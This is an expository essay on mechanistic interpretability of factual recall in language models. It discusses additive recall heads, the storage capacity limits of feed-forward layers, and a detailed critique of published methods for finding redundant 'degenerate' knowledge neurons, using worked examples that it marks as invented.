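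Not every behaviour has a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a second circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The researchers found a circuit that accounted for at least 85 per cent of the behaviour, deleted it from the set of candidate connections and ran the same search again. In four models, they found almost nothing the second time. They acknowledge that this search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections.

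### Additive recall of facts

For facts themselves, the most direct evidence favours addition. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their main tool, direct logit attribution, converts the vector that a component adds to the residual stream into the amount by which it raises or lowers each possible answer's score. For attention heads, they also split these amounts according to the words the head drew information from.

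Researchers found four types of component that contribute to a model's answer when it completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject heads draw on "The Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this whatever the question is, so a head that extracts sports still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads draw on "is in the country of" and promote many countries, largely regardless of the landmark. Mixed heads do some of both. The feed-forward layers at the last word promote a broad range of countries without favouring the right one.

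The model's highest-ranked wrong answers fit this account. When asked for the Eiffel Tower's country, the model ranked France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium matches only the relation, because it is a country, and Paris matches only the subject. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the main relation heads' activations with activations from prompts about other subjects. Average performance should have fallen if those heads had supplied the particular fact, but it did not.

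Suppose the subject heads add 4 to the scores of both Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 3 to the scores of both Italy and Spain. Italy ends up with 7, Rome with 4 and Spain with 3. Removing the relation heads leaves Italy tied with Rome at 4, and removing the subject heads instead leaves it tied with Spain at 3. The answer needs both contributions even though they just add up, so this is much closer to distributed storage than to redundancy.

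If the subject heads add 5 to Italy instead of 4, Italy still scores highest after the relation heads are removed, by 5 to 4. Someone who tested only that removal might conclude that the relation heads had duplicated the subject heads' work, even though the relation heads never distinguished Italy from Spain. The relation heads add 3 to Italy's margin over Rome and nothing to its margin over Spain, so an experiment that tracks only one rival can make them look essential or useless, depending on the rival.

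Chughtai and colleagues count contributions as additive only if the components differ meaningfully in which answers they promote. This definition excludes identical copies, so their study can't be used to estimate how common such copies are. They did examine the two strongest subject heads for each of four relations, and each head favoured the correct answer by itself, which resembles duplication. But attention heads only move information that is already in the residual stream. According to earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues build on, the early feed-forward layers gather facts about the subject at the subject's position, and later heads read them from there. Two heads that both promote Italy may therefore be reading the same vector. In that case the fact would be stored once and retrieved in two ways, and suppressing the heads would test only the retrieval.

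The study used 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, and in every case the right answer was already among the model's top ten. The researchers found the same types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. They did not try to measure how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy.

### What training might contribute

Training rewards a larger margin than the model needs to answer correctly, which is enough to explain much apparent redundancy without a second stored copy of the fact. With two possible answers, the usual loss for a fact is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. It never reaches zero, so training keeps rewarding a larger margin long after the model starts to answer correctly.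 The reward shrinks quickly, though, and the slope of the loss at a margin of 6 is about a nineteenth of the slope at 3.

Spare margin also helps a model recall facts from imperfect queries. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, trained a feed-forward layer to store a set of invented facts and placed it in a small transformer. The transformer's attention had to pick out one relevant token among irrelevant ones and pass it to the layer, but it did this imperfectly, so the layer received a slightly wrong query. In isolation, the layer had learned every fact once its smallest margin rose above zero, but the full transformer could not answer reliably until the margin was well above zero. A model that recalls facts from varied and cluttered text would therefore need more margin than a clean prompt requires, and the extra would look like surplus on a clean prompt.

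It is less clear why this margin should come from several components. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that a few simple, shallow circuits are easier for a model to learn than one deep one, and that small boosts to wrong answers matter little after softmax. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, on data with a hierarchical structure, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) tends towards symmetric solutions. These solutions spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate when one is lost. The result concerns idealised data, and it is still conjecture that this explains redundancy in how models store facts.

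Researchers have also proposed a more specific source of duplicate storage, which is that a model is trained on the same fact in many phrasings and stores something for each. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people to study the effect of phrasing. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text, but after training on questions about some of the people, they could answer hardly any questions about the rest. When the biographies appeared in several wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer most of those questions.

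Allen-Zhu and Li also trained simple classifiers to read the models' activations, and found that varied wording led the models to encode a person's details at the person's name. This points away from duplication, because a question in any wording contains the name, so details stored there can serve every wording. The classifiers show that the details were present at the name but can't rule out copies elsewhere, so the idea that models store a fact separately for each phrasing remains a conjecture without much support.

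The direction of the question is a better candidate. In tests, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer when asked about B and expected to give A, a failure known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this happens because the mechanism they found looks up facts about A at A's position and extracts B, but does not work in reverse. Modern models also use one vector for a word such as "Dodoma" as input in a question and another for it as output in an answer. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence "indirect and suggestive".

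If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, one that can answer both "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and "Dodoma is the capital of which country?" has learned two things where a person would see one. But the two mechanisms would not back each other up. A question about Tanzania activates the first, while the second works only when the input contains "Dodoma", the word the model has to produce. Deleting the fact would therefore mean removing both mechanisms, but the second would not explain why the model can still answer the Tanzania question after the first is suppressed.

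A model might also store a separate copy of a fact for each language, but this explanation raises the same difficulty and has less evidence behind it. The model could learn Tanzania's capital once from English text and again from Swahili text. It could also learn it only once, in neurons that both languages use, and Chen, Cao and colleagues did report neurons that matter to a fact in more than one language. Even if there were two copies, the Swahili one could help answer an English question only if English wording activated it. A direct test would be to suppress the neurons that matter in English, ask in Swahili, and then repeat with the languages swapped.

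The last proposal concerns questions with two steps, such as "The capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands is". The model has to work out the country before it can look up the capital. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If "Tanzania" emerges in a middle layer and the capitals are in earlier layers, the lookup comes too late, so a model that answers correctly would seem to need a second copy of the capital further up. (A model that writes out "Tanzania" as an intermediate step doesn't need one, because the word then enters as new input at the bottom.)

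This argument depends on the model taking the steps in order. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the model might instead add together separate contributions. "Kilimanjaro" could promote everything associated with Tanzania, including Dodoma, while "the capital" promotes capital cities. Dodoma would then have the highest total without a second lookup. They offer this as an idea for future work, so both this explanation and the one based on copies in later layers are conjectures. If a model relied on addition, its wrong answers to such questions should often be Dar es Salaam or another name associated with Tanzania.

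### What a second store would cost

A second store of a fact takes up room that the model could use for other facts, and capacity estimates give some idea of how much. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, again on invented people. They calculated the smallest number of bits that could encode the facts a model had learned and divided it by the number of parameters (individual weights). Models held about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times.

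Choosing one capital out of 200 takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a country's capital would therefore take about four parameters. A single neuron in BERT-base has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, enough at that rate for about 400 such facts. If the four or so knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found per fact served only that fact, they would take up space for about 1,600. BERT may store far less than 2 bits per parameter, but the gap is so large that a model could hardly devote one group of neurons to each fact, let alone two.

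There is a limit that no design can beat. Suppose a model must be able to store any assignment of $V$ possible answers to $F$ questions. There are $V^F$ such assignments, and distinguishing them takes $F \log_2 V$ bits. If each parameter holds at most $b$ bits, the number of parameters $W$ has to satisfy

$$W \geq \frac{F \log_2 V}{b}$$

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) cite several measurements in which trained language models approach the growth rate that this limit allows. To find out how a feed-forward layer can do so, they calculated weights directly instead of training them. Their layer first produces a compressed version of the answer's vector and then expands it with a linear step. It needs between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction. They also found that packing more facts into a layer made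 it harder for the rest of a transformer to use that layer.

The construction of Garcia and colleagues is simpler to analyse and says more about redundancy. The input weights are random, and the output weights are a sum with one term for each fact. The margin of fact $i$ over a rival answer $j$ then splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_{i,j} = \underbrace{\langle v_i - v_j,\, v_i\rangle\, K(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} \langle v_i - v_j,\, v_t\rangle\, K(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

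Here $k_i$ is the vector of the question and $v_i$ that of its answer, the angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors number by number and summing, and $K$ measures how similarly the hidden neurons respond to two questions. The signal comes from the fact itself. The cross-talk comes from all the other facts that share the same neurons and respond a little to the wrong question. For vectors that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that

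$$\gamma_{\min} \geq 1 - x, \qquad x = C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest margin of any fact, $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the length of the vectors and $C$ a constant. The layer has roughly $md$ parameters, so it can store a number of facts proportional to $W/\log W$. The limit above allows no faster growth. Earlier models with one fact per neuron fall well short of it.

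Every neuron in this layer contributes a little to every fact. Switching off a random half of the neurons halves the signal, but the cross-talk, which consists of many small terms of either sign, falls only by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The guaranteed margin therefore drops from $1 - x$ to about $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \sqrt{2}\,x)$. If $x$ is 0.3, the full layer has a margin of at least 0.7 and each half has one of about 0.29, so either half can supply every fact when the other is off. A suppression experiment would find two sufficient sets for each fact, and almost any other way of halving the layer would work equally well. This happens because the layer holds fewer facts than it could, not because a second copy of each fact was put in.

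Each half suffices on its own only while $x$ stays below about 0.71. Since $x$ grows with the square root of $F \log F$, the layer can then hold only about half as many facts as it otherwise could. The general limit gives the same result for any design. If two separate sets of parameters must each be able to supply all the facts without the other, each set needs the full $F \log_2 V$ bits, so the total doubles. When facts share neurons, a second store takes a few parameters' worth of space per fact instead of several whole neurons. A model that duplicated only its most frequently used facts would need extra space only for those.

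A model can survive the loss of any one group of neurons without storing two complete copies of a fact. If the rest of the network has already narrowed Tanzania's capital down to Dodoma or Dar es Salaam, a group of neurons needs to hold only one bit to settle the question, and a backup group needs only one more. Error-correcting codes can also reduce the storage needed. Suppose one group holds one bit, a second group holds another, and a third holds the exclusive-or of the two. No single group can supply both bits, but any two can, so the model can lose any one group while storing three bits instead of the four that two full copies would require. Whether trained models use anything like such a code is unknown.

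Measured capacity does not rule out duplication either. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter, counting each fact once however many times the model might have stored it. The figure held even after they rounded the weights to 8 bits each, and two full copies of every fact would use only 4 of those 8 bits. Growth in proportion to $W/\log W$ does not rule out duplication, because storing every fact twice would halve the number of facts at every model size without changing the growth rate.

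## Finding interchangeable neurons by testing pairs

One way to find neurons that can replace each other is to suppress them one at a time, then two at a time, and look for pairs that matter only when both are off. Chen and colleagues used this method to search for degenerate knowledge neurons in work posted in 2023 and published at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2024. BERT-base alone has about 680 million pairs of feed-forward neurons, so they first narrowed the search to each fact's knowledge neurons.

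### A different starting point for the scores

Dai and colleagues scored a neuron by turning it up from zero to its normal activation and adding up the effect on the right answer's probability. Chen and colleagues start from another value. They replace one word of the question with a blank (in models that fill in blanks) or an end-of-text marker (in models that predict the next word) and record the neuron's activation $w'$ on this damaged question. The score covers only the stretch from $w'$ to the normal activation $\bar{w}$:

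$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = (\bar{w} - w') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(w' + \alpha(\bar{w} - w'))}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

They call the method AMIG, short for architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The capital of Tanzania is" and 1.9 when a blank replaces "Tanzania". Its activation barely depends on the country, and AMIG credits it only with the effect of the last 0.1. If another neuron rises from 0.2 to 2.0, AMIG credits it with nearly all of its effect. A method that started from zero would credit both neurons in full, so AMIG should be better at excluding neurons that are active whatever the question is.

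The calculation may undo some of this. Chen and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the slope at several points, but their formula multiplies that average by $\bar{w}$, while the definition uses $\bar{w} - w'$. This may be only a misprint, but if they used the formula as written, the score for the neuron that goes from 1.9 to 2.0 would be 20 times too large.

They repeat the calculation for each word of the question, add up the results, and divide by the total for the neuron's layer. Neurons that score above a cut-off count as knowledge neurons. Because of the division, a neuron can score highly if it accounts for most of its layer's total, even when that layer contributes little to the answer.

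To compare AMIG with the older method, Chen and colleagues used English and Chinese questions from mLAMA, a multilingual collection of fill-in-the-blank facts. They tested m-BERT, a multilingual model that fills in blanks, and m-GPT, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. For each fact, they suppressed the neurons they had found and, in a separate run, amplified them. In each run, they divided the average change in the right answer's probability by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of another type, then added the two ratios to get the score.

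| Questions | Model | Method of Dai and colleagues | AMIG |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 |
| English | m-GPT | 5.207 | 5.603 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 5.439 | 7.859 |

Neurons that affected both facts equally would score 2, 1 from each ratio. A score of about 4 means that the neurons changed their own fact roughly twice as much as an unrelated one, so their selectivity is fairly modest. AMIG's advantage is large in Chinese (84 per cent for m-BERT and 44 per cent for m-GPT) but small in English (2 and 8 per cent), and the paper gives no margin of error. The ratios also don't show how large the effects are, since changes of 40 and 20 per cent give the same ratio as changes of 4 and 2 per cent.

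### Two thresholds

Let $N$ be the set of a fact's knowledge neurons and $P(N)$ the probability of the right answer when all of them are on. Chen and colleagues call a set $d$ of these neurons degenerate if it meets two conditions:

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \leq T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every proper subset } S \text{ of } d$$

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus d) > T_{\text{high}}$$

Here $N \setminus S$ means that the neurons in $S$ are off and the other knowledge neurons are on. $T_{\text{low}}$ is the largest fall in probability that counts as negligible, and $T_{\text{high}}$ is the fall above which a loss counts as serious. A proper subset of $d$ leaves out at least one of its neurons, so the fall must be negligible when only some of the neurons in $d$ are off and serious when all of them are. This definition is demanding because, if $d$ has five neurons, any one of them must be enough when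 the other four are off and the rest of the model is running.

Finding every such set takes a lot of computation because each of $n$ knowledge neurons can be on or off, which gives $2^n$ combinations. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that each degenerate set contains exactly two neurons. There are only $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the amount of computation grows with $n^2$.

| Knowledge neurons | Suppressions to test every combination | Suppressions to test single neurons and pairs |
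|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 465 |

At ten suppressions a second, an exhaustive search of 30 neurons would take about 3.4 years, and the pairwise search would take 47 seconds. But with ten neurons, the number in Chen and colleagues' invented example, the exhaustive search would take less than two minutes. They could have run it on a sample of facts to find out how much the pairwise search misses.

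### The search, by hand

The algorithm suppresses each knowledge neuron by itself and keeps those whose suppression lowers the probability by no more than $T_{\text{low}}$. It then suppresses every pair of these neurons and reports the pairs whose suppression lowers the probability by more than $T_{\text{high}}$.

The following run uses four knowledge neurons for Tanzania's capital, with $T_{\text{low}}$ at 0.05 and $T_{\text{high}}$ at 0.30. All the numbers are invented.

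| Neurons off | Probability of Dodoma | Fall | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| a | 0.88 | 0.02 | Candidate |
| b | 0.87 | 0.03 | Candidate |
| c | 0.86 | 0.04 | Candidate |
| d | 0.55 | 0.35 | Dropped |
| a and b | 0.40 | 0.50 | Degenerate pair |
| a and c | 0.83 | 0.07 | Rejected |
| b and c | 0.78 | 0.12 | Rejected |

The search takes seven suppressions instead of 15 and reports a and b. It drops d, which has the largest effect by itself, because nothing makes up for its loss.

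With a and b off, Dodoma still has a probability of 0.40 and could well be the model's first choice. Chen and colleagues write that a model in this state can no longer express the fact correctly, but their thresholds only require a fall in probability. Which pairs count also depends on the thresholds, and the paper doesn't give a value for either. If $T_{\text{high}}$ were 0.10, b and c would pass too. Even with a wide gap between the thresholds, two neurons that merely add to the same logit margin could pass, because after softmax, turning off the first may barely change the probability.

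The way the search selects candidates is also somewhat at odds with the requirements they must then meet. Scoring neurons one at a time tends to underrate those with substitutes, the ones Chen and colleagues were looking for. With AMIG's baseline and its rescaling by layer, a neuron can score highly even if suppressing it does little harm, but the list still favours neurons with a measurable effect of their own.

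### Layers and languages

The knowledge neurons lie mainly in the last layers of m-BERT, and in the early, middle and last layers of m-GPT. In each model, the degenerate pairs are spread across the layers in much the same way as the knowledge neurons, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that degeneracy is closely tied to the facts themselves. This is weak evidence, because the search draws its pairs from the knowledge neurons, and pairs picked from them at random would also tend to be spread this way.

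In a multilingual model, the two neurons in a pair could belong to separate copies of the fact, one for each language. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the search in BERT and GPT-2, which they treat as single-language models. They found degenerate pairs in both models and could use them to tell true statements from false ones.

So a model doesn't need multilingual training to have such pairs. Some of the pairs in m-BERT and m-GPT could still come from separate copies of a fact for different languages. If so, multilingual models should have more pairs per fact than comparable single-language models. Chen and colleagues report how the pairs are distributed over the layers but not how many each fact has, so we can't check this from their results.

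### What a pair is

Chen and colleagues' invented example has two sets of neurons, one containing neurons 1 and 2 and the other containing neurons 3, 4 and 5. Their algorithm, however, looks for two individual neurons that each make the other unnecessary. We can see why this difference matters by working out what the algorithm would report for four neurons in different arrangements.

| Which neurons are enough for the answer | Pairs the algorithm reports |
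|---|---|
| Either a or b | a–b |
| Any one of a, b and c | None |
| a and b together, or c and d together | a–c, a–d, b–c, b–d |

When any one of three neurons is enough for the model to recall a fact, the model still recalls it after any two are removed, so the search finds no interchangeable pair. The set of three meets the definition, but the shortcut tests only pairs, so a fact with more than one backup can appear to have none.

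In the last arrangement, neurons a and b form one store, and c and d form another. Suppressing a and b leaves c and d intact, so the model still answers and the algorithm rejects the pair. Suppressing a and c breaks both stores, so the algorithm reports a–c. The algorithm therefore reports only pairs that take one neuron from each store, and it rejects the two actual stores.

The wider definition doesn't cover sets like these. In the invented example, if each set needs all its neurons, losing 1 and 3 destroys recall. But 1 and 3 are only part of the five, so the definition requires the model to survive their loss. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues suggest that each "neuron" in the definition could itself be a set. That would cover their example if one suppressed only whole sets, but the condition as written applies to every proper subset of the combined neurons, including 1 and 3. They also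 don't explain how to find the sets.

The reported pairs may be enough to recover the groups. In the last row of the table, a and b never appear together, and neither do c and d. A researcher could group neurons that never pair with each other but share the same partners, then suppress each group as a whole. Chen and colleagues did not do this, so their example of two larger sets is only an illustration, and their search results concern single neurons.

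*Cracking Factual Knowledge*, a follow-up paper by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), criticises the earlier method for limiting each element of a degenerate set to two neurons, when a fact may need more. This criticism treats a pair as one store that needs both its neurons and has another pair as its backup. The preprint (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is more explicit and describes the earlier finding as pairs such as {a, b} and {c, d} that can each store the same fact. The 2023 algorithm would reject such pairs. Yet the preprint's tabulated results list the earlier method's output as having two components, which fits the reading in which each neuron is one component.

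A change of notation probably explains the confusion. The final result in both 2023 and 2025 was a collection of small sets. In 2023, the neurons within each set could substitute for one another, whereas in 2025 the neurons within a set work together and the sets can substitute for one another.

### Other facts and random pairs

Degeneracy also requires each part to do something that its substitute doesn't. Chen and colleagues write that one set of neurons "may also store" a second fact and the other set a third, but their definition doesn't require this, their algorithm doesn't check for it, and their experiments don't measure it for the pairs.

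*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) notes that a language model often holds more facts than it has neurons, which is a general reason to expect neurons to serve several facts. This makes it likely that the neurons in a pair also serve other facts, but doesn't make it likely that those other facts differ between the two neurons.

Chen and colleagues also did not compare the pairs with randomly chosen ones. With 30 candidates, the search tries 435 pairs and keeps the most damaging. If one pair in a hundred passed for reasons unrelated to the fact, the search would still report about four. A fair comparison would draw random neurons from the same layers, with equally small individual effects, and count how often suppressing two of them crosses $T_{\text{high}}$. It would also help to measure how suppressing each degenerate pair affects unrelated facts. The localisation scores include such a comparison,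 but only for all of a fact's knowledge neurons at once. Chen and colleagues have released their code in heng840's repository *AMIG*, which should make these checks easier to run.

Another problem is that the neurons on the starting list may not store facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. Eight neurons scored in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as Paris and Jupiter. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information and do not store it, but leaves open whether the same is true in BERT.

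The pair search partly guards against this by keeping only pairs that lower the probability when both neurons are disabled. But two neurons that route information could compensate for each other just as two that store it could. AMIG's different baseline might also remove some neurons that respond to almost any prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same neurons recur across facts, which would be a simple way to check whether it does.

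The most awkward result for the pair search comes from the same group. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested the old method again, using GPT-2, the larger model LLaMA2-7b, and a collection of dated facts called TempLAMA. The table gives the average relative change in the right answer's probability:

| Model | One of two components off | Both off |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | +0.79% | −0.89% |
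| LLaMA2-7b | +0.99% | −1.99% |

With both components off, a probability of 0.90 would fall to about 0.89 in GPT-2 and 0.88 in LLaMA2-7b. The 2025 published version reduces each row to the gap between the two changes, which is 1.68 for GPT-2 and 2.98 for LLaMA2-7b. For two components, the new method's gaps are 45.10 for GPT-2 and 12.80 for LLaMA2-7b.

Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage of the new method, but it also casts doubt on the old finding. A loss of one or two per cent is hard to reconcile with a search meant to keep only pairs whose joint suppression does serious damage. Perhaps $T_{\text{high}}$ was very low, or perhaps the retest treated each pair as a store and suppressed different combinations of neurons from those the 2023 algorithm had selected.

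## Finding interchangeable neuron groups by clustering their connections

Chen and colleagues followed up the pair search in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2025) by looking for interchangeable groups of any size. Their method, Neuronal Topology Clustering, groups a fact's knowledge neurons by how strongly they connect to one another, then keeps the groups that can produce the answer. It uses the same AMIG scores as before to select the knowledge neurons, so it can't find a store that AMIG missed.

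### What counts as a group

Chen and colleagues call each group a base degenerate component. A fact's degenerate knowledge neurons are a collection $D$ of such groups, $B_1$ to $B_s$, that meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Prob}(D) \approx \mathrm{Prob}(B_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Prob}(\emptyset) \ll \mathrm{Prob}(B_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $\mathrm{Prob}(B)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neurons in $B$ are active, and $\emptyset$ means all the groups are off. Any one group should therefore do about as well as all of them together, and the model should fail when none are active. Unlike the 2023 definition, this one covers two stores that each need several neurons.

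The paper doesn't say exactly what stays on when a group is "activated". Presumably the other groups are off and the rest of the model runs as usual, including any knowledge neurons that belong to no group. The definition also leaves out half of what degeneracy means, because neither condition requires a group to have any other function. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, by contrast, one group also stores China's capital and another also stores America's.

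### Distance and persistence

To form the groups, the method needs a distance between neurons. If neurons $A$ and $B$ are in adjacent layers and have a connection of weight $w_{AB}$, the distance is

$$d_{AB} = \left|\frac{1}{w_{AB}}\right|$$

so a strong connection makes two neurons close. If the neurons are more than one layer apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path between them through other knowledge neurons. Two neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, because information in a transformer does not pass between neurons of one layer.

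The method then raises a threshold $R$ from zero and joins any two neurons whose distance is below it. As $R$ grows, small clusters form and merge into larger ones. A cluster that forms at $R_1$ and merges into a larger one at $R_2$ has a persistence of $R_2 - R_1$. Persistence comes from topological data analysis, which treats structures as more likely to be real if they survive over a wide range of scales.

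Clusters have to pass two filters. A cluster's persistence must be more than 0.5 times the largest persistence found for that fact, and the answer must have a probability of at least 0.3 when the cluster is active. Chen and colleagues tried multipliers from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first filter and cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second, and chose the values that worked best.

The second filter is looser than the definition. If the model gives Dodoma a probability of 0.95 with every group on, a group that yields only 0.3 still passes, even though 0.3 is not "about the same". Neither filter checks that the answer disappears when all the groups are off, so a cluster of irrelevant neurons would pass whenever the rest of the model could answer without the groups.

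### Four neurons, by hand

Chen and colleagues sketch the clustering for four neurons without giving numbers. Suppose neuron a is in layer 5, b in layer 6, and c and d in layer 7, with connection weights of 1 from a to b, 0.5 from b to c, and 0.125 from b to d. The distances are then 1, 2 and 8.

| Threshold $R$ | Clusters just above it | Persistence of the new cluster |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | a, b, c and d separately | – |
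| 1 | {a, b} and d, c separately | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | {a, b, c} and d separately | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| 8 | {a, b, c, d} | Never merges |

The largest finite persistence is 6, so a cluster needs a persistence of more than 3 to pass. The cluster {a, b, c} passes, but {a, b} doesn't. If Dodoma has a probability of at least 0.3 with {a, b, c} active, then {a, b, c} becomes a base degenerate component.

Degeneracy requires more than one group. Suppose we add a neuron e in layer 8 that has a connection of weight 0.25 with d and almost none with c. Now {d, e} forms at 4 and merges with {a, b, c} at 8. Its persistence of 4 also passes, so the fact has two candidate stores.

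The path rule makes no difference to these clusters. The shortest path from a to c has length 1 + 2 = 3, but the two neurons joined the same cluster when $R$ reached 2. The same holds in general, because every step in a path shorter than $R$ is also shorter than $R$. The clusters therefore depend only on links between adjacent layers, and a group can't skip a layer. The method could not find a store consisting of one neuron in layer 3 and one in layer 9, with no knowledge neurons in between.

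Using the reciprocal of the weight as the distance causes a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues wanted to find tightly connected neurons, but this method can favour loosely connected ones. For example, one cluster might have an internal connection of weight 1 and a strongest outside connection of 0.5, while another has weights of 0.02 and 0.01. In both, the outside connection is half as strong as the internal one. But the first cluster lasts from distance 1 to 2 and the second from 50 to 100, so if both belonged to the same fact, the filter would discard the first. Measuring distance by the logarithm of the weight would treat the two clusters alike.

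### What a connection between two neurons could be

In a simple feed-forward network, one number links each unit to each unit in the next layer. A transformer has no such number, because its neurons influence one another only through the residual stream. The paper doesn't give a formula for $w_{AB}$. The natural choice would be to multiply what $A$ writes with what $B$ reads:

$$w_{AB} = k_B \cdot v_A$$

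This is how much the input to $B$ rises when the activation of $A$ rises by 1, counting only the direct route through the stream. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls such a product a virtual weight and notes that it describes the connection only up to a factor that changes from prompt to prompt. The factor changes because a normalisation step rescales the vector by an input-dependent amount before each layer reads from the stream.

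Virtual weights also exist between layers that are far apart. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses them to map connections from any earlier part of a model to any later one, but counts a connection only if the two parts align far better than chance would predict. Neuronal Topology Clustering has no such requirement. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, so many of the weak connections that dominate persistence may be due to chance.

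LLaMA2 adds another choice, because its neurons have gates. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, as *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes, and multiplies what they read. Its contribution to the stream is

$$f(g \cdot x)\,(k \cdot x)\,v$$

where $g$ is the gate's reading vector. An earlier neuron therefore has two virtual weights to each gated neuron. They need not be similar, since *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that the two reading vectors are roughly at right angles in many neurons. A neuron could be close by one measure and far away by the other.

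Gates also make the distances partly arbitrary. If we divide $k$ by 4 and multiply $v$ by 4, the neuron's contribution stays the same. Suppose the four neurons above are gated, $k$ defines the connection weights, and we rescale b in this way. The distance from a to b grows from 1 to 4, while the distance from b to c shrinks to 0.5 and the distance from b to d shrinks to 2. The clustering now leaves out a and produces {b, c} and {b, c, d}, which both pass the persistence filter. The supposed store has changed even though the network still computes the same function. Training may favour some scales over others, so the weights of a real model are not completely arbitrary, but there is no reason for the scale to reflect where a fact is stored.

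Another gap in the method is that, as described, it would keep both {b, c} and {b, c, d} in the rescaled example. These groups can't be alternatives, because switching off the larger one also switches off the smaller one.

An appendix lists several of the method's simplifications. The distance ignores a weight's sign, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it. The method assumes a simple relation between weight and distance, and it adds distances along a path, although multiplying them might be better. It also leaves out all neurons except knowledge neurons and ignores which neurons are active on a given prompt. The list doesn't include the residual stream.

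Even with a perfect distance measure, it's not obvious that connected neurons form a store. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhu and Li as evidence that tightly connected neurons tend to hold knowledge together. But a strong connection mainly means that one neuron drives another. Two neurons can both raise the score for Dodoma without influencing each other. If they are in the same layer, the method can group them only through a neuron in a neighbouring layer.

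### The Generalized Curvature Ratio

Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b with TempLAMA, whose questions cover facts such as sports teams, employers and political offices from 2010 to 2020. For each fact, they switched off one group, then two, and so on up to all $n$, and recorded the relative fall in the right answer's probability at each step, $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_n$. If the groups are degenerate, the fall should stay small until the last group is switched off.

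They measure how sudden the last step is with the Generalized Curvature Ratio (GCR):

$$\mathrm{GCR} = \frac{|\Delta_n - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_{n-1}$, the falls with at least one group still on, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. With two groups there is only one such fall and no spread to divide by, so the score becomes $|\Delta_2 - \Delta_1|$. This score is a difference in percentage points, while the score for three or more groups is a ratio with no unit, so averaging the two mixes different kinds of quantity.

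Some invented results for three groups show how the ratio behaves:

| Falls with one and two groups off (%) | Fall with all three off (%) | GCR |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 and 10 | 50 | 41 |
| 4 and 14 | 50 | 8.2 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 2 | 39 |
| 20 and 24 | 2 | 10 |

The first two rows have the same average partial fall and the same final fall, but one has a score five times as high as the other because its partial falls are closer together. In the third row, switching off all the groups barely harms the model, so these neurons can hardly be storing the fact, yet the score is nearly as high as in the first row. The last row shows the opposite of degeneracy, since switching off all the groups does less harm than switching off some, but the formula takes the absolute value and still gives a fairly high score of 10.

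Chen and colleagues report an example of this last pattern in their 2024 preprint. When one rival method was applied to LLaMA2 with three groups, the average fall was 22.3 per cent with some groups off and 6.5 per cent with all of them off. In the published table, this method scores 5.33 for three groups.

Two groups can get a good score even if only one of them matters. Suppose switching off group A lowers the probability by 50 per cent, switching off group B does nothing, and switching off both lowers it by 50 per cent. The average for a single group is 25 per cent, so the score is 25, although B is irrelevant. Reporting the fall for each group separately would have shown this.

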